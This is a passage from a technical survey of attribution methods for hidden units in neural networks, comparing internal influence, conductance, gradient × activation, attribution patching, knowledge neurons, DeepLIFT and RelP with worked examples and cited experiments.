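If internal influence finds the units that a network uses for a class, those units should be able to recognise the class without the others. This was the idea behind Leino and colleagues' comparison of influence with activation on VGG16, which used the network's first fully connected layer. For each class, they took the following steps:

1. Average the gradient of the class's output probability over images of that class, for every unit in the layer.
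2. Keep the α units with the highest positive influence and the β units with the most negative influence.
3. Multiply the activations of all other units by zero and leave the rest of the network as it is.
4. Treat the result as a yes-or-no classifier, which answers yes when the class still has the highest score.
5. Repeat with different values of α and β, and keep the pair with the best recall, which is the proportion of the class's images that the classifier recognises.

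They call such a reduced network an expert if it has higher recall than the full network and its precision, the proportion of its yes answers that are correct, is at least comparable. The recall for the five randomly selected classes was:

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
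| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

The best settings used less than a quarter of the layer's units. With about 1% of the units, those chosen by influence could already match the full network, while those chosen by activation recognised no images of the class.

Part of the gain from removing three quarters of the layer probably comes from losing units that support competing classes, which leaves the target class ahead more often. This could also cause false positives, but precision was 1.0 in every case, including for the full network. A classifier with a thousand classes rarely has perfect precision on any of them, so the test may have contained few images that were easy to confuse with the target. The comparison is good evidence that influence works better than activation for this purpose. It leaves out conductance and gradient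 × activation, so it provides no evidence that sensitivity works better than the other two meanings of importance.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, used experts to reduce a classifier's bias. They trained a VGG16 network to predict whether photographs of celebrities were labelled "attractive". It predicted the more common answer 7.7 percentage points more often than that answer occurred. They attribute this kind of bias to training, which can give too much weight to many weakly predictive features when data are scarce. If more of these features point to one class, predictions tilt towards it. Keeping only the most influential units reduced the bias to 0.2 points, while accuracy went from 79.6% to 79.9%. But these units were just before the final layer, which the paper treats as linear, so a unit's influence is its outgoing weight for any distribution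 of interest. The result therefore supports removing units with small weights, but doesn't test averaging over a distribution.

### The disputed sign

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Their example is the one-unit network f(x) = −x, g(y) = y, where the influence is +1 and the conductance is −1. Changing the distribution of interest doesn't change the influence, because the gradient of g is 1 everywhere.

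Both numbers describe this network correctly. The conductance of −1 accounts for the fall in the output as x moved from 0 to 1. The +1 means that raising the activation from −1 to −0.9 would raise the output by 0.1. We need the −1 to explain why the output is low, and the +1 to choose which way to push the unit. Pushing the activation down because its conductance is −1 would lower the output further.

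Conductance and line-averaged influence have the same sign if a unit's activation only rises along the path and the gradient never changes sign. Their signs can differ if the activation falls below its baseline value or the gradient changes sign.

Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the problem to two factors that conductance includes and internal influence omits, the change in the input and the unit's response to the input. They point out that the numbers representing the words are mostly negative in their sentiment classifier, where influence correlated negatively with the effects of ablation. This explanation is incomplete, because a negative input raises a unit's activation if the unit's weight is also negative. The sign of the change in activation therefore depends on both factors.

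### Must the scores add up?

Leino and colleagues reply by distinguishing attribution, the amount of the output that belongs to a unit, from influence, the output's sensitivity to that unit. The objection about the sign assumes completeness, which they see no reason to require of a measure of sensitivity. They add that completeness isn't universal even among game theory's power indices, which measure how much each voter matters under a voting rule. They cite the mathematician Philip Straffin, who showed that the choice between two such indices depends on how statistically independent the voters are.

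Consider a committee in which A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. It passes if A and at least one of the others vote yes. If the members vote yes with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, the probability that it passes is

$$G=p_A\,(p_B+p_C-p_B\,p_C)$$

A member is decisive if the result depends on their vote, given how the others voted. The derivative of G with respect to a member's probability is the chance that this member is decisive.

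| Assumption about the voters | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each votes yes independently with probability ½ (Banzhaf index) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| All share one probability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 (Shapley–Shubik index) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The analogy is close because both rows contain average gradients of the same function. The Banzhaf index is the gradient at the point (½, ½, ½). The Shapley–Shubik index is the average gradient over the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). *Partial Homogeneity Structure And Its Impact On Players’ Power. Hybrid Power Indices* (2014) treats the two as the extreme cases of a larger family.

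In the committee example, each voter's probability changes by exactly 1 along the line, so the average gradient already equals the voter's share. Hidden units change by different amounts and at different rates. Internal influence doesn't account for these differences, so the scores of hidden units don't usually add up to the total change in the output.

Other work on voting supports the distinction between sensitivity and share but not the appeal to Straffin. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) separate power as influence, a voter's ability to affect the result, from power as an expected share in a prize that the winners divide. They assign the Banzhaf measure to the first and the Shapley–Shubik index to the second, and see no general reason why a property essential to one should hold for the other. Shares of a fixed prize must add up to the whole, but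 several voters can be decisive at once, so the sum of their chances of being decisive is not the group's total influence. However, Felsenthal and Machover reject attempts to justify the Shapley–Shubik index through models of how coalitions form. They think the two indices measure different things, whereas Straffin thinks they measure the same thing under different assumptions about the voters.

In the ICLR version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues call their axioms "very natural" but give no argument for why a measure of sensitivity should satisfy completeness. Leino and colleagues are more cautious and suspect that attribution and influence have complementary uses.

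### Why one score cannot do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in general no score for the inputs alone can both add up and reflect the current sensitivity. They consider functions that are linear within each of several regions, such as ReLU networks. Their local requirement, weak dependence, is that the scores within a region depend only on the linear function that applies there. Their version of completeness requires that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input.

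A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, but a saliency map has only D scores, so it can't represent all D + 1 numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret avoid this problem by also giving scores to the constants inside the network.

Their example uses a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. It is 0 elsewhere, but the straight lines below never enter that region. The baseline is (0, 0). If x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two hidden units that copy the inputs, the units' conductances equal the IG scores. The table also lists each unit's internal influence, averaged over the same line.

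| Input | Gradient at the input | Conductance | Influence over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 1.67, 2.33 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 | 2.5, 1.5 |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to the first unit as to the second. Conductance ranks the second unit higher at (1.5, 1.5), because most of the line from the baseline to that input lies in the region where the second unit has the larger weight. Srinivas and Fleuret find this ranking counter-intuitive, but it correctly describes how the output grew from 0 to 6.

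The scores in the last column have neither advantage. They leave out the change in activation, so they lack completeness and don't add up to the output. They also average the gradient over the line, so they lose its local meaning and vary among inputs that share the same linear function.

In all their experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues defined internal influence as the gradient averaged along the line from baseline to input. To score a neuron for a whole class, they computed this average for each image and then combined the results. They did not test the method Leino and colleagues used to find their experts, which averages the gradients at the images themselves. The experimental results of Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore apply only to averages along the line, though their example of a score with the wrong sign applies to every distribution of interest.

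A fair test would also have to suit both kinds of score. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local scores, which describe sensitivity, separately from global ones, which estimate a change in the output. A local score must be multiplied by the change in the input to estimate the change in the output.

Later evidence from the research group behind internal influence also favours conductance, at least when internal influence is averaged over a straight line. Lu and colleagues used each measure to choose internal representations of words in BERT, set the others to zero, and tested the reduced model on seven language tasks, each with two possible answers. Accuracy was 71% to 95% with conductance, 49% to 71% with internal influence, and 52% to 60% with a random choice. They had expected conductance to do well because it closely resembles the measure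 they were proposing. They again averaged internal influence over a straight line, this time starting from the representation of a masked word, so this comparison also left out the class average that produced the experts.

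## Gradient times activation: importance as the estimated effect of removal

The arguments for conductance and internal influence both start from axioms about what importance should mean. We can instead define a hidden unit's importance as how much the output changes when we remove the unit. A good score then predicts this change without running the network separately for each unit, and gradient × activation is the simplest such prediction.

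### Why removal is a useful standard

If a score of 2 means that the output will fall by 2 when we set a unit to zero, we can test it by running the network once with that unit set to zero. Scores that represent shares can't be tested this way. In the earlier network with output y₁y₂, the conductances were 1/4 and 3/4, and no experiment on the two units could show that 1/2 and 1/2 would have been wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues nevertheless judged all methods, including those designed to compute shares, by how closely the summed scores of a group of neurons matched the change in output after ablating the group.

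Treating scores as effects of removal also explains why the scores in a layer need not add up to the output. Suppose the output is y₁y₂, with y₁ = y₂ = 1. Setting either unit to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each unit has an effect of 1, which is also its gradient × activation score. The scores add up to 2, while the output is 1, because both units are necessary for the output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that ablating filters one by one is much like computing a gradient in one large step, so this kind of test artificially favours gradient × activation. They are right about the resemblance, but it counts against the score only if the score is meant for something other than predicting the effect of removing units. Anyone who plans to delete, edit or suppress individual units needs that prediction.

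### The first-order estimate

Let y be the activations of a layer, and let rⱼ be the reference value to which we set unit j. The other units in the layer keep their values, and everything later in the network responds to the change. The effect of removal is

$$\Delta_j = g(y_1,\dots,y_j,\dots,y_n)-g(y_1,\dots,r_j,\dots,y_n)$$

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces g with its tangent at the actual activations:

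$$g(y_1,\dots,r_j,\dots,y_n)\approx g(y)+(r_j-y_j)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}(y)$$

Subtracting this from g(y) gives

$$\Delta_j\approx (y_j-r_j)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}(y)$$

This is gradient × difference. If the reference is zero, it becomes gradient × activation.

For a smooth g, the score differs from the true effect by ½(yⱼ − rⱼ)² times the second derivative of g with respect to yⱼ at some point between rⱼ and yⱼ. So the estimate is good if yⱼ is close to rⱼ or if g is nearly linear in yⱼ between them. If all later nonlinearities are ReLUs, the estimate is exact as long as none of them switches on or off as the unit's activation changes from yⱼ to rⱼ.

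The reference value defines what removal means. Zero is the simplest choice, but Arora and colleagues point out that zeroing units can produce activations unlike those the network normally computes. They mostly use each unit's average activation when they test a set of neurons by ablation.

### Why one backward pass is enough

Ablation needs a new run for each unit because every removal has different consequences in the later layers. Backpropagation avoids these runs by reusing its own results. It starts at the output and computes the derivatives for each layer l from those it has just computed for layer l + 1:

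$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j^{(l)}}=\sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_k^{(l+1)}}\;\frac{\partial y_k^{(l+1)}}{\partial y_j^{(l)}}$$

A single backward pass computes the derivative of the output with respect to every hidden unit. The forward pass has already produced the activations, so each score takes one more multiplication. Taking reference activations from a second input adds one forward pass. Each backward pass covers only one output number, so scoring the units for ten classes takes ten backward passes.

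We estimate the effect of removing a whole filter by adding up the products for its units. This sum doesn't account for the way removing some units can change the effect of removing others.

### From pruning to attribution patching

The first people to need such estimates were engineers who wanted smaller networks. In 2016, Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues at Nvidia used a Taylor expansion to decide which filters to prune from image classifiers. They multiplied each filter's activations by the gradient of the training loss and deleted the filters with the smallest products in absolute value.

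Grad-CAM, a heatmap method from the same year, combines the same two quantities, but to show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of a filter in the last convolutional layer, multiplies the filter's activations by this average, and sums the results across filters. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) describe its heatmaps as coarse but good at distinguishing classes.

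In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching for language models. It estimates the result of activation patching, an ablation that replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on a contrasting prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The contrasting prompt swaps the two names' roles, and the output L is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. For a component n, the estimate is

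$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x_{\text{patch}})-n(x_{\text{original}})\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\Big|_{x_{\text{original}}}$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. This is gradient × difference with the opposite sign, because it predicts the output after the replacement minus the output before. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the model relies on it to form a sentence. The score therefore concerns only what differs between the prompts, in this case who gives the book to whom.

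### When the tangent misleads

The estimate fails when g is nonlinear between the reference and the actual activation. In the earlier one-unit example, with activation y = 1.1 and output max(y − 1, 0), gradient × activation is 1.1, while conductance is 0.1. Setting the unit to zero reduces the output from 0.1 to 0, so the effect of removal is also 0.1.

As y decreases from 1.1 to 0, the tangent at y = 1.1 falls to −1, but the real output stops falling at y = 1. The score therefore includes the real drop of 0.1 plus a further drop of 1 that doesn't happen.

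Dhamdhere and colleagues mention that the score can also have the wrong sign in an example of this kind. Suppose the unit also lowers the output through a second connection, so that g(y) = max(y − 1, 0) − 0.5y. At y = 1.1 the output is −0.45, and removing the unit would raise it to 0. The drop in output from removal is therefore −0.45, but the gradient is 0.5, so the score is 1.1 × 0.5 = +0.55. We would wrongly conclude that the unit raises the output.

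A reference closer to the actual activation can reduce the error. With a reference of 1 instead of 0, the estimate in the first example is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is exact. Attribution patching with similar prompts has this advantage because most activations differ only slightly between the prompts.

### Integrating over one unit

We can remove the error by collecting the gradient along the whole way from rⱼ to yⱼ while the other units in the layer stay fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

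$$(y_j-r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\big(y_1,\dots,r_j+\alpha(y_j-r_j),\dots,y_n\big)\,d\alpha = g(y)-g(y_1,\dots,r_j,\dots,y_n)$$

The right-hand side is Δⱼ, the exact effect of ablating the unit. In the first example above, the gradient is 0 as y rises from 0 to 1, then 1 as y rises from 1 to 1.1. The average gradient is 1/11, and multiplying this by 1.1 gives 0.1.

The result is exact, but there is little reason to compute it this way. Approximating the integral with 20 steps takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes for one unit, while a single ablation run gives the exact number. Each unit also needs its own set of passes, so the method loses the main advantage of gradients.

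### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses this single-unit integral to look for the neurons with which BERT recalls facts. BERT receives sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and the output is the probability it gives the correct answer. A neuron's score is the integral as its activation rises from zero to its actual value, approximated with 20 steps. The exact integral equals how much this probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

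To separate neurons for a fact from those for a particular wording, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" used about nine prompts per fact. It selected the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score for each prompt, then kept only those that recurred across most of the prompts. It started by requiring 70% of the prompts and adjusted this threshold for each relation, such as "capital of", until facts had two to five neurons on average. The small number is therefore partly a result of the procedure and is weak evidence that BERT stores a fact in so few places.

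They compared these neurons with ones chosen by activation alone:

| | Chosen by the integral | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability after setting the neurons to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
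| Change after doubling their activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The open-source project *knowledge neurons* repeated the suppression and doubling experiments on a closely related version of BERT. It reports similar results, except that suppression affected unrelated facts slightly more.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the outgoing weights of these neurons. For each neuron, they subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The prediction changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of predictions and never produced the intended answer.

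The reported running time is too short for the published formula, which scales neurons one at a time. This version of BERT has 36,864 feed-forward neurons (12 layers of 3,072), so the formula would need about 6.6 million passes with 20 steps and nine prompts. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact on V100 graphics processors, which would mean about half a million passes per second. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together takes only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 passes, which is realistic. The software therefore almost certainly scales whole layers, which makes the method IG-activations with a zero baseline. For the output y₁y₂ with both activations at 1, the published formula gives each unit a score of 1, while whole-layer scaling gives each 1/2.

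This difference affects how much the suppression experiment proves. Under the published formula, a neuron's score equals the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero on the prompt used to compute the score, so the experiment would test only whether the effects carry over to several neurons at once and to different prompts. With whole-layer scaling, a high-scoring neuron may have little effect on its own, so the 29% drop is stronger evidence. The doubling experiment is informative in both cases because it moves activations beyond the range of the integral.

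### Do the neurons store knowledge?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They searched for the neurons BERT uses to choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one for the singular and one for the plural. The search identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun that they tested. Suppressing it also lowered the probability of plural words that were not used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

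These two neurons are in the same upper layers as knowledge neurons, and the method narrows grammar down to a few neurons about as well as it does facts. But suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode which words tend to occur together, and that this does not amount to knowledge.

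They also found that editing the neurons seldom changes which answer the model prefers. In the grammar tests, at most 5.2% of predictions flipped. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which the edits produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

These findings are consistent with the scores predicting the effect of removal. If an answer has a probability of 80%, a relative drop of 29% leaves it at 57%, still ahead of every alternative. The critique applies to the name "knowledge neuron", which adds an interpretation that the score can't support. The evidence from grammar is stronger than the low flip rates, because it shows that the method doesn't pick out a type of neuron specific to facts. The low flip rates show that a handful of neurons rarely determines an answer, but the fact could still be stored across many more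 neurons in the same layers.

### Back to the cheap version

Even whole-layer integrals take a lot of computation in large models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* follows the knowledge neurons method but scores every neuron in models with up to 20 billion parameters, so it replaces the integral with gradient × activation, the estimate that the integral was meant to improve. This cuts the number of passes by at least a factor of 20 compared with a 20-step integral. The study presents the product as a first-order estimate of how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron's activation were zero.

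### DeepLIFT: a slope over the whole distance

Other methods keep the single backward pass but change the slopes it uses. DeepLIFT replaces the tangent of each nonlinear function with the straight line between its value at the reference and its actual value. For a function f whose input has moved from z₀ to z, the slope is

$$m=\frac{f(z)-f(z_0)}{z-z_0}$$

DeepLIFT calls this the Rescale rule. It combines the slopes backwards through the network by the chain rule, as backpropagation does with derivatives, then multiplies each unit's result by that unit's difference from its reference. In the example with output max(y − 1, 0), the slope is 0.1/1.1, so the unit's score is 0.1 instead of 1.1.

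However, the slope is calculated as if all units move to their references together. Let the output be max(y₁ + y₂ − 1, 0), with both activations at 1 and both references at 0. Moving from the references to these activations raises the sum inside the function by 2 and the output by 1, so the slope is 1/2 and each unit scores 1/2. But removing either unit alone lowers the output by 1, from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change between the units, as conductance would, while gradient × activation predicts the effect of each removal correctly. DeepLIFT is therefore better described as a fast way to compute each unit's share of the change, even though Shrikumar and colleagues test it as a predictor of ablation.

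A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions that cancel at the input to a nonlinear function. It gives the positive and negative parts separate slopes, each averaged over the two orders in which the parts could be added. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that RevealCancel addresses failures that the Rescale rule shares with IG, but introduces its own complications. Both rules depend on how the network computes its function, as the earlier example with √x₂ showed.

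### RelP: freezing parts of the network

RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the slopes in transformers, the architecture of current language models. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output's value backwards and tries to keep the total constant from layer to layer. The score is again a difference in activation times a slope. To get the slope, RelP treats certain factors as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's predictions don't change. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method independently at about the same time, freeze the following factors in Llama 3.1:

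| Part of the network | What it computes | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²) | The divisor |
| SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | The factor σ(x) |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from other words, Σ Aₖvₖ | The weights Aₖ |

A theorem by Euler explains why normalisation causes trouble for the plain product. If multiplying all inputs of a function f by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ, then

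$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x)$$

Doubling every input of a normalisation step leaves its output unchanged, apart from the small effect of the constant ε. Its degree of homogeneity k is therefore 0, and the products of gradient and activation just before the step add up to zero. Measured by this total, everything earlier in the network contributed nothing. If the divisor is treated as a constant when computing gradients, the step becomes linear, so k = 1 and the products add up to the step's output.

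For SiLU, freezing σ(x) has the same effect as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero. At x = 2, SiLU's value is 1.76 and its derivative is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the derivative gives 2.18. Multiplying it by the frozen factor, 0.88, gives 1.76, which is exactly how much SiLU's value would fall if x were set to zero.

Attention weights determine which earlier words the model draws on, and they depend on the activations of earlier layers. If these weights are frozen, a neuron that helps direct attention to the right word gets no credit for doing so. Its score includes only its effect on the content that attention then passes on.

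### The half rule

Gated layers, which most current language models use in their feed-forward part, need one more correction. Each neuron in such a layer computes two weighted sums of the layer's input x. Call them a = u·x and b = v·x, where u and v are the neuron's two sets of weights. The activation is h = SiLU(a) · b, which we can write as h = s·a·b with s = σ(a) frozen. The gradient with respect to x is

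$$\nabla_x h = s\,(b\,u+a\,v)$$

Multiplying by the input and adding up gives

$$x\cdot\nabla_x h = s\,(b\,a+a\,b)=2h$$

The plain product counts the activation twice because x enters through both a and b, which is Euler's theorem with k = 2. RelP halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply, which brings the total back to h. Without this half rule, the score would double at each gated layer in the backward pass, so a path through three of them would count eight times.

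Arora and colleagues use this result to prove that RelP satisfies completeness without an integral when the reference is zero. The half rule also gives the right answer when the whole input x is removed, since h is then lost only once. But removing a unit that feeds only the sum a would reduce both a and h to zero, while the half rule assigns the unit only h/2. Here too, making the scores add up can make them worse at predicting the effect of a single removal.

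Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP matched activation patching results more closely than attribution patching did in all eight language models they tested.

### Rank first, then intervene

If a score is a prediction of the effect of removing a neuron, it can be tested by intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* recommends doing this for the most important predictions.

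Arora and colleagues used this approach to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP gave 257 neurons high scores. They picked 23 of these neurons that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the group for the general concept of a state didn't change the top answer, despite the group's high scores.

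Interventions also need controls. The study of legal reasoning averaged each neuron's score over training examples, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and measured accuracy on new questions. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 86.35% to 0.23%, compared with 84.69% after removing the same number of random neurons. But random removal cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Swiss law exams from 35.0% to 9.8%.

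A fall to zero is also hard to interpret. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, but Llama without its top-ranked neurons scored 0.0%, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. Of the 5,570 neurons selected for each task in this model, 2,055 were on the lists for all seven tasks, from law to translation. The model needs the selected neurons, but many of them probably have little to do with legal reasoning. The study therefore also removed the shared neurons from the lists and tested each remaining set on the other tasks.

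Intervening on only the top-ranked neurons can show that some scores are too high, but it misses important neurons that were ranked too low to be tested, for example because their gradient is close to zero.

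## Do hidden-unit scores escape saturation?

Whether saturation hides an important hidden unit depends on where the flat region lies. Suppose we split the network at a hidden layer, so that F = g∘h, where h maps the input to the layer and g maps the layer to the output. Scoring the hidden layer instead of the input avoids saturation in h but not in g. By the chain rule, an input's gradient is a sum over the units of the output's response to the unit times the unit's response to the input. It vanishes if the output doesn't respond to the units, the units don't respond to the input, or the terms cancel. The gradient of a hidden unit is only the output's response to that unit, so a flat h cannot make it zero.

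### Flat regions above and below the layer

Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which the flat region is above the hidden layer. A single unit computes y = 2x, the output is z = min(y, 1), and x moves from 0 to 1. (They print max instead of min, but with max the output would still be rising at x = 1.) The output reaches 1 when x is 1/2 and stays there while y rises to 2. The gradient with respect to y is therefore 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half.

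Gradient × activation uses only the gradient at the end, so it gives y a score of 2 × 0 = 0. Internal influence averages the gradient along the line and gives 1/2. Conductance also multiplies by the rate at which y rises, which is 2:

$$\int_0^{1/2} 1\cdot 2\,d\alpha = 1$$

This is the full change in the output, all of which came through y.

For a flat region below the layer, take the units h₁ = x and h₂ = max(x − 1, 0), with output F = h₁ − h₂. As x rises from 0, the output rises to 1 and then stops, because h₂ cancels any further increase in h₁. At x = 2, the gradient with respect to the input is 1 − 1 = 0. But the output is linear in the two units, with gradients 1 and −1 everywhere. Their activations at x = 2 are 2 and 1, so gradient × activation gives them scores of 2 and −1, as does conductance.

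| Score | y, with output min(y, 1) | h₁, with output h₁ − h₂ | h₂, with output h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Internal influence along the line | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Drop in output when the unit is set to zero | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Gradient × activation still needs a suitable reference value, even when g is linear. For positive x, h₁ − h₂ equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which a network can compute with the single unit u = ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 this unit is inactive, so its activation and its gradient × activation score are both 0. At the baseline x = 0 its activation is 1, so gradient × difference gives (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, which is also the conductance. The only extra information this calculation needs is the unit's activation at the baseline, so no integral is required.

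Later layers have less of the network above them, so there are fewer places where g can be flat. It also matters whether we score a neuron before its own nonlinear function, which makes that function part of g, or after it, which makes it part of h. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) added a curvature correction to attribution patching, which estimates in one pass what happens when we replace an activation. The correction reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons scored before their nonlinear function, but by only 2–7% for neurons scored after it. This suggests that scoring neurons after their own function avoids much of the curvature problem, though that problem is broader than saturation.

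### When a score of zero is correct

A zero score from gradient × activation can be correct. Suppose two units feed the output min(y₁ + y₂, 1), and both activations have risen from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero for both units, and setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1 because the sum only falls from 2 to 1. Zero is therefore the correct effect of removing one unit. Conductance gives each unit 1/2, which is a reasonable way to divide the output's rise but doesn't match the effect of removing either unit. For a single saturated unit with output min(y, 1), by contrast, removal takes the network out of the flat region and lowers the output to 0, so gradient × activation gives the wrong estimate of the removal effect it is meant to measure.

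An active unit can also have near-zero conductance without any saturation. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, studied a neuron in a classifier of handwritten digits that was very active on images of a 3 but had little conductance for the output "3". They split this conductance among the 16,384 paths from the neuron to the output and found that large positive and negative contributions cancelled. These contributions were about as large as those for outputs on which the neuron had a strong net effect, so the low conductance didn't mean that later units barely responded to it. They chose this neuron because of its unusual profile, so the example doesn't show how common such cancellation is.

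### Why researchers score logits

A classifier's last step is usually a softmax, which turns one number per class, the logit z, into a probability:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c}=p_c\,(1-p_c)$$

The derivative is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain that the input does or doesn't belong to the class. This saturation occurs after the last hidden layer, so computing scores at a later hidden layer doesn't avoid it.

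Suppose there are two classes, one with a logit of 0 and the other with a logit equal to a single unit's activation, which is 10. The second class then has a probability of 0.99995. Gradient × activation is 10 for the logit but only 0.00045 for the probability. Setting the unit to zero would lower the probability to 0.5, a drop about a thousand times larger than the probability-based score.

With two classes, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every unit, so it doesn't change their ranking on a single input, but it does affect averages over many inputs. The factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so an example at 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.99. Leino and colleagues found their experts by averaging gradients of a class's probability, so images that the network recognised with near certainty had little effect on which units they kept. Taking the logarithm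 of the probability helps only when the probability is low. With two classes, the factor becomes 1 − p, which is large when p is low but still vanishes as p approaches 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore scored the logit of the predicted class, and Shrikumar and colleagues also used logits, explicitly to avoid saturation. Logits have a drawback of their own. A unit that raises every logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet it gets a positive score for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the unit's average score over all classes. In language models, a common solution is to score the difference between two logits, as Arora and colleagues did with the singular and plural forms of a verb. This difference has a simple meaning, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

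$$z_a-z_b=\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The logit difference keeps changing however certain the model is, so a large score need not mean a visible change in the answer. In the two-class example, raising the difference from 10 to 12 moves the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.999994.

### Saturated attention weights

Scoring logits removes the final softmax, but a transformer has another one in every attention head. The head compares a query vector from the current word with a key vector from each word it can draw on, to give that word a score. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much information the head copies from each word. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in its score hardly affects it, so a neuron that helps to form the query or key gets almost no credit, even if removing it would direct the head to another word. *Whose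 Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α). With two words and a weight of 0.001, raising the score by 6.9 increases the weight to about 0.5, while the gradient predicts 0.008. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and many of these could change an attention weight substantially.

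The gradient can also vanish when no single weight is extreme. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the derivative of the output z with respect to attention score aⱼ as

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

where s stands for the attention weights and gₖ for the output's gradient with respect to weight k. If two words carry the same information, their g values are equal. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, raising the score of one of them only takes weight from the other, and the output stays the same. Lowering both scores together would change it. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset, though the count depends on the thresholds they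 chose. As with min(y₁ + y₂, 1), the zero gradient correctly predicts that lowering one score alone does nothing, but it hides the fact that the output depends on the pair.

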